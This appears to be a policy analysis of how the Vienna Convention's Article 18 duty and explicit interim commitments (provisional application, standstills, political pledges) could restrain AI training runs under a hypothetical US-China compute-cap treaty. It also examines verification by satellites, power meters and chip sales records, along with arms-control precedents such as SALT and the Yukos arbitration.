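| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in added safeguards |

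In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This stage usually follows the long main training run on text. Developers save copies of a model throughout training to recover from hardware failures, and they can resume from the same copies after a deliberate pause. Stopping a run therefore need not waste the work already done, although idle chips are expensive.

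This weakens any claim by a signatory that it could not halt a run without destroying it. But the pauses are poor evidence of how companies would respond to a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to restart, and had strong reasons of their own to fix their security. They would have much less reason to accept a pause of ten or twenty months while waiting for foreign legislatures to ratify a treaty. A company might sue, or move its work to a run that the order did not cover.

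A pause can also achieve only so much, because training is easy to restart. A developer could save an unfinished model, wait for its government to renounce its signature, and resume training the same day.

### Moving training abroad

A developer might instead move the run to a country that has not signed the treaty. The host government would owe no Article 18 duty, but the developer's home state would still owe one. Attribution does not depend on where the chips are, so a run ordered by the US government would be attributed to the United States whether the data center was in Texas or abroad.

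If a private company conducted a training run abroad, its home state's responsibility would again depend on what that state's officials did. If they licensed chip exports for a run above the cap, the license would be the act to challenge. The case would be weaker if they had approved the chips years earlier for ordinary commercial use. *Corfu Channel* would provide less support for a case against the home state, because the run would take place on another state's territory.

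Governments can regulate their own companies abroad, though gaps in the law may make this difficult. The United States could treat sending a half-trained model to a foreign data center as an export. But a developer that rented foreign chips and began from scratch would have no trained model to export, and controls on chips already abroad might not cover remote use. American investment rules that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems with more than 10^25 operations of training compute. Congress might close the gap by applying a similar threshold to AI development by American companies in any country.

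Enforcement would depend on knowing who was using which chips. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. If officials have trouble tracking physical chips through an intermediary, they would have at least as much trouble tracking a customer who rents computing time through one.

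A developer could move training abroad quickly only if suitable chips were already running there. If the gap between signature and entry into force were short, the main risk would therefore come from existing foreign clusters, particularly those owned by American or Chinese companies. To prevent such a move, a signatory would need to regulate its companies wherever they train, and to do so before they moved.

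## Detecting a breach and enforcing the duty before the treaty is in force

A government that suspects another signatory of breaching the Article 18 duty has to find the evidence by itself. Until the treaty enters into force, there are normally no inspectors and no declarations of chips, and nobody has a right to enter a data center. (States can set up a preparatory commission to do some of this work early.)

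Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification of an AI treaty into three tasks: monitoring declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect the first two to stay feasible even if dangerous models come to need much less compute, but not the third. Before the treaty enters into force, detecting a breach depends on finding what other signatories have not disclosed.

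### What satellites can see

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Analysts can recognize them in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat a site can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers draw. Epoch AI estimates power this way, and according to its *Methodology*, the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. But the method can fail badly. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

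Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute in early November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The rest may be missing only because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where many local governments put building and air quality permits online. Permits are harder to find in much of the world, and Chinese substations are often indoors. China can therefore probably learn more from open sources about American construction than the United States can about Chinese construction, though both governments also have spy satellites.

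Smaller sites are easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 MW, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would take nine and a half months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, just short enough to fit between New START's signing and its entry into force. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take four years. Sites using Chinese chips would be easier to spot because the chips use more power for the same work. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws 170 MW for about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, a 10 MW site would need about 20 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

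Before the treaty enters into force, a government could hardly use one small hidden site to train far above a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It might instead spread the run over several sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a growing problem for inspectors. It might also choose a building that reveals little from above, since a standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. But the easiest place for a forbidden run would be a large, publicly known data center.

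### What the chips are doing

A satellite image sometimes shows whether a data center is running. In an August 2026 image of Horinger, Epoch AI could tell that one building was operating because the moving fans had left colored marks. But chips need cooling both when they train a model and when they answer customers' questions, so the marks did not show which they were doing.

Outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can measure a training run, because chips sit in buildings and leave sales records. A run's FLOP depends on how many chips were used, how efficiently and for how long, and the developer keeps those records on its own computers. Horinger could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in ten months if it only trained one model, but it would do no training if it only served customers. Allowing for an error of 1.4 times in either direction, an observer could establish only an upper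 limit on the size of any single run there, and that limit would be somewhere between 6 × 10^26 and 12 × 10^26 FLOP.

Power readings taken at the site would reveal more. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging their results, which takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm in a whole facility's power supply. On simulated data, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations. A meter running around the clock would raise about three false alarms a day at that rate, so analysts would need to combine many observations. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on power readings from a real facility, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can also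 trigger it.

A positive reading from a power meter would show that training was under way, but not how much compute had gone into a particular model. The meter also has to be protected from tampering by the operator, for example as a secured clamp on the site's input cable. Before entry into force, no signatory has to let a rival install one. A government can also study the electricity grid from farther away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which would be hard to conceal on a public grid. But a state could avoid the grid, because some naval reactors can generate that much power.

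### Sales records, leaks and releases

Sales records can give a rough total for each country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named owner. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners, so at least hundreds of thousands of chips could be almost anywhere.

Smuggling makes China's total especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of this uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators detect around 25 percent of smuggling, but allowed for 10 to 80 percent. The interval spans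 about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the order for 300,000 in the hypothetical treaty's first test case.

Such evidence also comes late. US prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 through a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. The allegations became public long after officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer. In customs records from 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The analysis of those figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is dated September 2026.

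Companies voluntarily disclose a good deal, including their sites' power capacity and chip counts. But they often keep secret who is renting a data center, and they have no duty to announce an internal model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a requirement for suppliers to identify their customers.

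The best evidence about a particular run would come from someone who had worked on it or from the developer's own records. An engineer could give its size and start date, and might know whether officials had ordered it. But governments cannot count on finding such a person, especially at a site with few employees. A government that obtains the evidence by spying may be unable to publish it without exposing its source, and other states would then have to take its word.

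An open-weight release is much easier to prove than a hidden training run, because the publisher usually announces it and anyone can download the model and test it for dangerous capabilities. The accusing state would still have to show that the other government was responsible and perhaps that it knew what the model could do. By the time the tests were finished, though, thousands of people might have copies, and it would be too late to stop the release. A hidden training run could in principle be stopped while it was still happening, if anyone could prove that it was.

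### Why no court could probably hear the case

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Some have accepted it in advance for legal disputes in general. The United States did so in 1946 but withdrew in 1985, while Nicaragua's case about the contras was still before the Court. The People's Republic of China has never made such a general acceptance. Two states can also agree to submit a particular dispute, but a government accused of a secret training run would have little reason to agree.

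Many treaties let their parties take disputes about the treaty to the Court, and an AI treaty could do the same. But the dispute clause normally takes effect with the rest of the treaty. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a few provisions, such as those on ratification and entry into force, apply as soon as states adopt the text, because the treaty could not otherwise begin. Dispute settlement is not normally one of them. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, to which China made its reservation, would not help either, because it covers disputes about whether a treaty is invalid or has ended, not disputes about a signatory's duty.

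States can get around this by agreeing to apply the dispute clause provisionally. Rydberg recounts that Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009, but never ratified it. Shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos brought claims under the treaty's arbitration clause and in 2014 won about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

Other possible signatories, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada, accept the Court's general jurisdiction with various exceptions, so one of them could in principle sue another. But the companies most likely to carry out a forbidden run are American or Chinese.

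The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The accused state would not have to consent, but the opinion would not bind it. The Court took about 19 months to deliver its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, nearly as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to enter into force after it opened for signature. The Court can much more quickly order a state to refrain from an action while a case is pending, but only if it seems to have jurisdiction. If the Court ruled against the United States or China, either could veto a Security Council resolution to enforce the judgment, as the United States did after losing a case to Nicaragua.

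### *Opel Austria* and the twelve-day gap

The closest any modern court has come to enforcing Article 18 was in a dispute over a customs duty on gearboxes. Opel Austria, a subsidiary of General Motors, had built a plant in Vienna with public aid of up to 15 percent of the eligible investment. The European Commission objected that the aid was incompatible with a 1972 free trade agreement. The European Community, Austria and several other countries had meanwhile negotiated the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, which prohibits customs duties between its members. On 13 December 1993 the Community deposited the last approval the agreement needed to enter into force on 1 January. A week later, twelve days before that date, the Council of the European Union imposed a 4.9 percent duty on Opel's gearboxes.

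Opel asked an EU court to annul the import duty, arguing in part that it defeated the object and purpose of the EEA Agreement. The Council accepted that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention reflected customary law and bound the Community. But it argued that the import duty was compatible with the agreement, and that a rule about relations between states gave a company no rights.

In *Opel Austria GmbH v Council of the European Union* (1997), the Court of First Instance avoided this second objection by turning to EU law. It described Article 18 as an expression of good faith, and said that good faith has a counterpart in the EU principle of legitimate expectations, which protects businesses when a public body has given them justified hopes. Because the Community had already deposited its approval and the date of entry into force was certain, traders could challenge any measure contrary to provisions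 that individuals would soon be able to rely on in court (direct effect), such as the ban on customs duties.

The Court of First Instance also objected that the regulation had created two contradictory rules on the same imports, and that the Council had backdated the issue of the official journal that contained it. The court ruled in Opel's favor and annulled the regulation.

Opel had to show only that the duty on its gearboxes conflicted with a provision of the treaty. That is a far lower standard than the one in Article 18, which would have required Opel to prove that a small duty on one company's gearboxes would defeat a treaty covering much of Europe. The case is consistent with Rydberg's finding that no court has ever held a state in breach of Article 18 itself.

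The reasoning would be hard to apply to a limit on training runs. The Council was days away from being bound, whereas a signatory that has not ratified may never be bound. The EU court also had authority over the Council without needing its consent, and no court has that authority over the United States and China in a dispute between them. A tariff ban protects traders, who can sue, but an arms limit mainly protects other states. A court can also cancel a customs duty and the importer can get its money back, but no ruling can undo a finished training run.

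The Opel ruling would not help much even with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU has ratified. Nobody knows yet when that convention will enter into force, so a company could not meet the conditions Opel met. A claim in an American court would face a simpler problem, because a treaty the United States has not ratified is not part of American law.

### What an injured signatory could do

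A signatory with no court to go to can still respond directly, usually starting with a private or public protest and a demand that the other state stop. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require a state in breach to end its wrongful conduct and repair the damage. If a training run is still going, the demand is clear, and the developer can easily comply by saving the model and pausing the run. If the run has finished, the injured state could ask the other state to delete the model, but it could not verify the deletion. It could also ask for compensation, though the loss of a technical lead would be hard to price.

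The injured state could also take countermeasures, which are acts that would ordinarily break an obligation to the other state but are lawful as a response to that state's own breach. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted that the United States could answer a French breach of an aviation agreement by barring some French flights to Los Angeles. In a dispute over AI, the injured state might suspend an agreement on scientific cooperation or data sharing.

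The Commission's articles set strict conditions on countermeasures. A state may take them only to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it, and they must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must normally demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate first. A state that misjudges the facts or the law is itself in breach, which is a serious risk because both would be uncertain under Article 18. No state seems to have taken countermeasures expressly over a breach of Article 18.

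A government might not need countermeasures, because it could end visits, impose sanctions or tighten export controls without breaking any obligation. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 without relying on Article 18. A government could also refuse to ratify the treaty, which is always lawful.

A matching training run, the most tempting response, would be difficult to defend as a countermeasure because a state cannot easily reverse it and a second large model does nothing to make the first state comply. If the first run breached the duty, an identical run by the other signatory would probably breach it too, unless the first had already completely defeated the treaty's purpose, so a careful government would renounce its signature before it started training.

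Russia left the START II arms control treaty with the United States in this way in 2002, before the treaty had entered into force. In a statement quoted by Rydberg, the Russian foreign ministry cited the American failure to ratify START II and the American withdrawal from an earlier treaty limiting missile defenses. It declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound to avoid actions that could deprive START II of its purpose.

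Signatories could not use Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a party suspend or end a treaty after another party's "material breach", before the treaty is in force. The Convention defines a party as a state for which the treaty is in force, so there are no parties yet. A material breach usually means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and those provisions do not yet bind signatories. The injured state would also have nothing to suspend, because it has not begun to perform the treaty.

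### Whether the duty matters without a court

International law affects what government lawyers advise and what officials feel able to do. There is some evidence that Article 18 has had this kind of influence, even though no court has found a breach of the duty, states rarely invoke it, and a signatory can escape it by sending a letter.

In 1977 Canada and the United States signed a fisheries agreement and behaved as if it already applied, without formally agreeing to do so. According to Rydberg, a memorandum from Canada's Legal Affairs Bureau stated that a signatory had to avoid defeating the agreement's purpose in any case. In 2010 the EU was provisionally applying an agreement to share financial data with the United States when the European Parliament asked for a two-week suspension. The Council refused, arguing that the EU's signature made suspension impossible. Rydberg doubts that a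 mere suspension would have defeated the agreement. Parliament soon voted the agreement down, but the Council had still used the duty as a reason to keep in place an arrangement it wanted anyway.

Governments have also taken formal steps to end the duty, as the United States did in 2002 for the Rome Statute. It then persuaded many countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Rydberg argues that the United States breached Article 18 by seeking these promises while it was still a signatory. But the first agreement, with Romania, dates from August 2002, three months after the American note ending the duty. This order suggests that the administration wanted to be free of the duty before it began to undermine the Court, although it had other reasons to renounce a treaty it strongly opposed.

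A government that formally renounced its signature to an AI treaty before a large training run would warn the other signatories that the run might be coming, and it would have to defend the decision to allies and voters. If it started the run without renouncing, it would risk an employee revealing a breach of international law as well as a secret. Neither prospect would stop a government that thought a decisive advantage was within reach. The duty is more likely to matter when officials already disagree about whether to go ahead, because it gives the cautious ones a legal argument.

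### How accusations could restart the race

The same duty could also make a government's suspicions worse. An American analyst might think there is a 20 percent chance that China is training above an agreed cap, then see a new satellite image of a Chinese data center working at full power. If training sites always look like this and sites serving customers look like this 90 percent of the time, the image should raise the analyst's estimate only to 22 percent. A colleague who started at 80 percent would end at 82. Both could claim that the image supported their view, and the more suspicious one might have more influence.

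The law would do little to settle the argument, because each government could apply the narrow reading of Article 18 to its own training runs and the wide one to its rival's. A government that waited for better evidence might fall behind, because a large run can be over in a month, while a smuggling case or a customs discrepancy may take a year to emerge. But a government that started its own run as a precaution, and turned out to be wrong about its rival, would give that rival good reason to complain.

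The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in the 1980s. In January 1984, the White House accused the Soviet Union of violations. Days later, the Soviet government replied with its own accusations, including that new American missiles in Europe circumvented SALT II. No court or inspectorate could decide who was right. Both countries had been keeping to the treaty's main limits as a matter of policy, but in May 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations and announced that the United States would no longer be guided by those limits. That November, the US Air Force put into service a cruise missile bomber that took the country over one of them.

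## Choosing between the Article 18 duty and an explicit interim commitment

The American and Soviet governments could argue about SALT II for years partly because Article 18 does not specify which acts it forbids. States can avoid much of this kind of dispute by agreeing, when they sign, what each will do until the treaty enters into force. They can apply some of the treaty's articles early, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. They can also agree to a separate standstill, which is a promise not to do in the meantime what the treaty will prohibit, or make a political pledge with no legal force. The table compares these options with relying on Article 18 alone.

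| Form | Precision | Legal force | Speed | Domestic approval | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 alone | Low | Binding, but no court has found a breach | Automatic at signature | None beyond the power to sign | A clear statement that the state will not join |
| Provisional application | High, because the treaty's own articles apply | Binding | At signature or on a later declaration | Often needed, and some constitutions forbid it | Notice, plus any waiting period in the treaty |
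| Separate standstill | High for prohibitions | Depends on what the states intend | At signature, if negotiators settle it in time | Depends on whether it binds | Whatever the states agree |
| Political pledge | As high as the governments choose | None | Immediate | Usually none | Immediate |

### Relying on Article 18

Negotiators do not have to do anything to secure the Article 18 duty, because it begins at signature even if the treaty does not mention it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not provide for provisional application, so for thirty years its signatories have had no legal duty under it except the Article 18 duty. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so there is no numerical threshold to dispute. But the duty did not cover tests before signature, and China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed. China and the United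 States have also declared moratoriums on testing, so it is hard to tell how much further their signatures have restrained them.

When a treaty's entry into force is long delayed, a state that has ratified it may owe less than one that has only signed. Britain and France ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998, so their interim duty falls under Article 18(b), which has an exception for undue delay. After nearly three decades, they could argue that their duty has lapsed. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Article 18 has no such exception for states that have only signed. An AI treaty held up in one legislature could raise the same problem much sooner, since the largest training run would grow 25-fold in two years at the recent rate.

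Under the hypothetical treaty between the United States and China, Article 18 would probably not prohibit a single training run at five times the cap of 10^26 FLOP. Governments that want to prevent such a run before the treaty enters into force would need to agree on an explicit interim commitment.

### Applying selected articles early

Drafters have used provisional application in quite different ways.

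| Treaty | What applied early | From when | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | Supporting provisions, but not the limits on weapons | Signature | Both states, in the treaty's protocol |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Data exchange, consultation and some related rules, then the whole treaty | Signature, then July 1992 | All the signatories together |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Articles 6 and 7, on prohibited transfers and export decisions | A declaration made at signature or ratification | Each state for itself |
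| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Article 1(1), the ban on mines | A declaration made at ratification | Each state for itself |

Neither New START nor the European treaty, which limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, applied its main limits from signature. Doing so would have achieved little, because New START gave its two parties seven years after entry into force to reach its limits, and the European treaty gave its members 40 months. A cap on training runs is more like the landmine ban, because a government can comply on the first day by not starting a run. A required cut in chip stocks would take time, so it would be poorly suited to early application.

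The European treaty does show the value of exchanging data early. Before signing in November 1990, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, outside the treaty's area. Its figures at signature also left out the equipment of several units it had assigned to coastal defense. Western governments objected, and the two sides settled the matter in June 1991, before the US Senate voted. An AI treaty could apply only its declaration of large clusters before entry into force. This would not stop anyone from training a model, but it could expose a similar disagreement while governments could still refuse to ratify.

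The Arms Trade Treaty and the landmine convention let each state choose whether to declare an interim commitment. Article 23 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which Rydberg quotes, allows a state to do so as early as signature. Article 18 of the landmine convention (unrelated to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention) allows it only when the state ratifies or otherwise consents to be bound, so the commitment can cover the wait for other states to ratify but not the wait for the state's own parliament. With an AI treaty, the worry is mostly about the time between US signature and Senate approval, so the Arms Trade Treaty is the better model.

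States can also arrange early application after they have finished negotiating a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) allows them to do this through a separate treaty, a conference resolution or a declaration that the other states expressly accept. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared that it would apply the convention at once instead of waiting a month for it to take effect. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and nobody objected, but the guide now calls for the other states to accept such a declaration expressly.

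Provisional application also gives an injured state a response that it lacks under Article 18. According to the International Law Commission, a state can respond to a material breach by suspending provisional application toward the offending state alone, then resume it once that state has remedied the breach. If China materially breached an interim training cap, the United States could lawfully stop observing the cap toward China without abandoning the treaty.

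The Commission notes that most provisionally applied treaties are bilateral. Germany, for example, has agreed to apply about 51 bilateral agreements provisionally since 1949, but only 19 multilateral ones, according to GPIL's *Germany's position and practice on provisional application of treaties* (2021). Provisionally applying an AI treaty between the United States and China would therefore be fairly normal in form, although the subject would be unusual.

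### The Yukos awards

Provisional application can make a state fully liable under a treaty it never ratifies. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, and its government waited twenty months before sending it to the Duma, the lower house of parliament. The Duma never approved it, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia* (2020).

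Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities presented the oil company Yukos with tax demands of more than $24 billion, which it could not pay. The High Court of Justice's *Hulley v Russia* (2026) recounts what followed. Yukos's main production company was sold at auction for $9.37 billion to a newly formed buyer, which the state oil company Rosneft quickly acquired. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Three companies that had held about 61 percent of its shares claimed compensation for unlawful expropriation. The arbitrators cut the damages by a quarter because Yukos had committed some tax fraud, but made no reduction for Russia's not having ratified the Energy Charter Treaty. They awarded the three companies about $50 billion.

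Russia's provisional application of the Energy Charter Treaty ended on 19 October 2009, but six weeks later the arbitrators still held that they could hear the case. Generally, ending provisional application does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. The Energy Charter Treaty also protects existing investments for another twenty years.

Russia's main defense was an exception in the treaty for provisional application that conflicted with a signatory's "constitution, laws or regulations". The arbitrators thought the exception applied only if a state's law prohibited provisional application in general. The District Court of The Hague instead compared the treaty with Russian law article by article. In 2016 it annulled the awards because Russian law did not provide for this kind of arbitration. An appeal court reinstated them in 2020. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court endorsed the article-by-article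 comparison but rejected the requirement that Russian law itself provide for the arbitration (Meerdink, 2021, *Supreme Court confirms Tribunal's jurisdiction in Yukos case*; Meerdink's firm represented the shareholders). On this view, a treaty provision does not conflict with national law just because national law does not address the subject.

An AI treaty with the same exception would invite the same dispute. No US statute limits the size of a training run, but on the Dutch court's reading the lack of such a law would not release the United States from an interim cap. American lawyers could answer that the Constitution leaves such a limit on private companies to Congress, which looks more like a real conflict with domestic law. Chinese lawyers would apply different laws and might reach a different result, so neither government could be sure at signature what the other had promised.

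Exceptions of this kind can also last far longer than intended. When governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in 1948, they exempted existing national laws from much of the agreement where the two conflicted. The agreement never entered into force definitively, and some of the exempted laws survived until the World Trade Organization's rules replaced the arrangement in 1995.

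The litigation over Yukos has continued for almost two decades after the company ceased to exist. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court sent one issue, alleged fraud in the arbitration, to another court (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*). Russia lost there as well, and on 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed its last appeal, calling the ruling "a definitive end" to the matter (AP, 2025). The English High Court rejected Russia's objections to enforcement in March 2026, except on about $50 million of legal costs, according to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*.

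By March 2026 the former Yukos shareholders had recovered only about $1.9 million, mostly from the sale of vodka trademarks (The Moscow Times (2026), *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute*). That is about 0.003 percent of their claim, which interest had raised to more than $65 billion. Russia has appealed in England, where the Court of Appeal ordered it in October to put up nearly £1 million as security (Simson (2026), *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In November a judge in Washington put the American enforcement suit on hold (Dreid (2026), *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*). On 30 November Russia was still arguing that the shareholders could not seize land it owns in Kensington (Beaver (2026), *Russia's London Land Targeted In $66B Yukos Award Fight*).

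The shareholders could bring their case only because one of the treaty's articles lets investors take states to arbitration, and that article applied provisionally along with the rest. A limit on training runs would give no private investor a comparable claim, so an AI treaty is unlikely to produce a $50 billion award. But the case showed that a state can be held to obligations it has accepted only provisionally. Government lawyers who remember it will examine each article before agreeing to apply it early, and some will advise against applying any.

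### The 1972 standstill

The United States and the Soviet Union used a simpler method for the SALT I agreements, a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement freezing the number of launchers for offensive ones. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes, under the heading "Standstill", the statements that the two delegations exchanged.

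On 6 May 1972, less than three weeks before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov offered an understanding that both countries would "in fact observe the obligations" of the agreements from the date of signature. The American delegation agreed in principle on 20 May but reworded the offer so that, until ratification, neither country "would take any action prohibited by the agreements after they had entered into force". The understanding would end if either country gave notice that it did not intend to ratify or approve the agreements. The Soviet delegation accepted this wording.

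The American version is narrower than the Soviet one because "action prohibited" covers only what a state must not do. The Soviet term, "obligations", would also include things a state must do, such as dismantling old launchers. From the day the hypothetical AI treaty was signed, the American version would forbid runs above the cap and the publication of dangerous models. It would not require either country to declare its clusters, and it would forbid hiding them only if the treaty itself banned concealment, as the interim agreement did where concealment impeded verification.

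A standstill of this kind inherits the treaty's faults along with its prohibitions. The interim agreement prohibited starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, five weeks after signature, so the standstill still allowed either country to start one in June. An agreed statement allowed both countries to finish silos already under construction at signature, but it did not specify whether they could finish silos started between signature and 1 July.

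It is unclear whether the exchange legally bound either country. The delegations recorded it as a "common understanding", and the phrase "prepared to proceed on the basis" is weaker than a normal undertaking. Even if it was only political, it would have helped a lawyer interpret Article 18. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's context includes any agreement that all the parties make in connection with its conclusion. A standstill on runs above 10^26 FLOP would therefore be strong evidence that the signatories regarded such runs as damaging to the treaty's purpose, a point they could otherwise dispute for years.

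The standstill needed to last only 130 days, until the agreements entered into force on 3 October, and both governments wanted them. This was an easy test, so it does not show that a standstill would survive a long delay in the Senate.

### Seven years of restraint under SALT II

In 1980, with the Senate's debate on SALT II on hold, President Carter announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made a similar statement. President Reagan opposed the treaty but kept most of this policy. In May 1982 he said that the United States would "refrain from actions which undercut" existing strategic arms agreements so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. By the White House's account, the Article 18 duty had ended by then, so for about five years the policy rested only on each government's expectation of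 what the other would do.

The restraint affected real weapons. SALT II would have allowed each country 1,200 ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. In 1985 a new American submarine, the *Alaska*, was about to take the United States over that number. Reagan decided to dismantle an older one, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay within the limit. The Soviet Union retired older submarines as it built new ones.

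But the two governments never treated the whole treaty as if it were in force. The treaty would have required each of them to come down to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers by 1981. The Soviet Union had 2,504 at signature and did not make that reduction, and American officials generally held it only to 2,504. The pledge worked as a freeze, and the required reductions never took effect because the treaty was never ratified.

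The condition of "equal restraint" let each government decide whether the other had complied. By 1985 the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of testing a second new type of intercontinental missile, when SALT II allowed only one. Soviet officials answered that the missile, the SS-25, was a permitted modernization of an old one. The two countries had a commission to discuss such complaints but had not settled this one when Reagan ended the policy in May 1986.

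The pledge lasted almost seven years after signature, although either country could have dropped it overnight. It outlived the treaty, which would have expired on 31 December 1985. It probably lasted in large part because satellites could count the submarines and missile silos it covered. An American president would find it much harder to know whether China was still showing equal restraint in training AI, because satellites cannot count the operations in a training run. A pledge not to publish dangerous models would be easier to maintain than one not to train them, because publication is easier to detect.

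### What Washington and Beijing could promise

US law limits what a president can commit to alone. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act, at 22 U.S.C. 2573, prohibits action under any statute if that action would "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The exceptions are treaties made with the Senate's consent and limits that Congress authorizes in a new law. The Nixon administration used the second exception in 1972 for the interim agreement on offensive missiles. Congress authorized its approval on 30 September, four months after the signing.

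The statute already existed when the delegations exchanged their standstill, which is a reason to think that American officials did not regard the standstill as creating a new legal obligation. Carter and Reagan also avoided the problem under SALT II by stating a policy, which does not obligate the country to anything.

It is unclear whether the statute would cover an AI treaty. A commercial language model is not obviously an "armament", but a general cap on training would also restrict models built for the Department of War, which could be militarily significant. If the statute applies, the president could not make an interim cap legally binding without approval from the Senate or Congress. Even if it does not, the president has no general power to stop private training runs. The president could therefore pledge, without Congress, that the government would not order or fund a run above the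 cap. A binding promise that included companies would almost certainly need legislation, which a Senate filibuster could block.

Provisional application does not avoid these limits, and the International Law Commission stresses that it is not a way to bypass domestic procedures. But a state that agrees to provisional application without proper authority may still be bound. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a commitment by citing its own rules about who may conclude treaties only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. An American president who agreed to apply a training cap from signature could therefore leave the country with an international duty that nobody in Washington had the power to carry out. The administration's lawyers would want to avoid that, and so should the other signatory, which would gain a legal claim against the United States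 without any actual restraint on American training.

China's procedure makes an early binding promise easier. Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the State Council can approve agreements that do not conflict with Chinese law and are not important enough to go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. A narrow standstill might qualify, and if it did not, the committee could consider it at its next session. China could then be enforcing a binding standstill at home within weeks, while the United States might still be waiting for a vote.

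For a treaty between these two countries, a written standstill on the 1972 model seems the most practical choice. It can be as precise as provisional application, and it avoids an argument in Washington about treaty powers as long as the text is plainly political. However, American compliance would depend on companies' cooperation. A statute passed before signature would fix this, and would also allow the two governments to make the standstill binding if they wished.

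### Arguments against an explicit commitment

Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty that restricted them immediately. A state can now sign to show support and decide later whether to accept the limits, and an interim cap would take away much of that freedom. The Arms Trade Treaty and the landmine convention deal with this by making early application optional. But if twenty countries without frontier developers accepted the cap early and the United States and China did not, frontier AI development would not change. Those two signatures may be worth more than a hundred others, so drafters could reasonably require the interim cap for the United States and China and leave it optional for everyone else.

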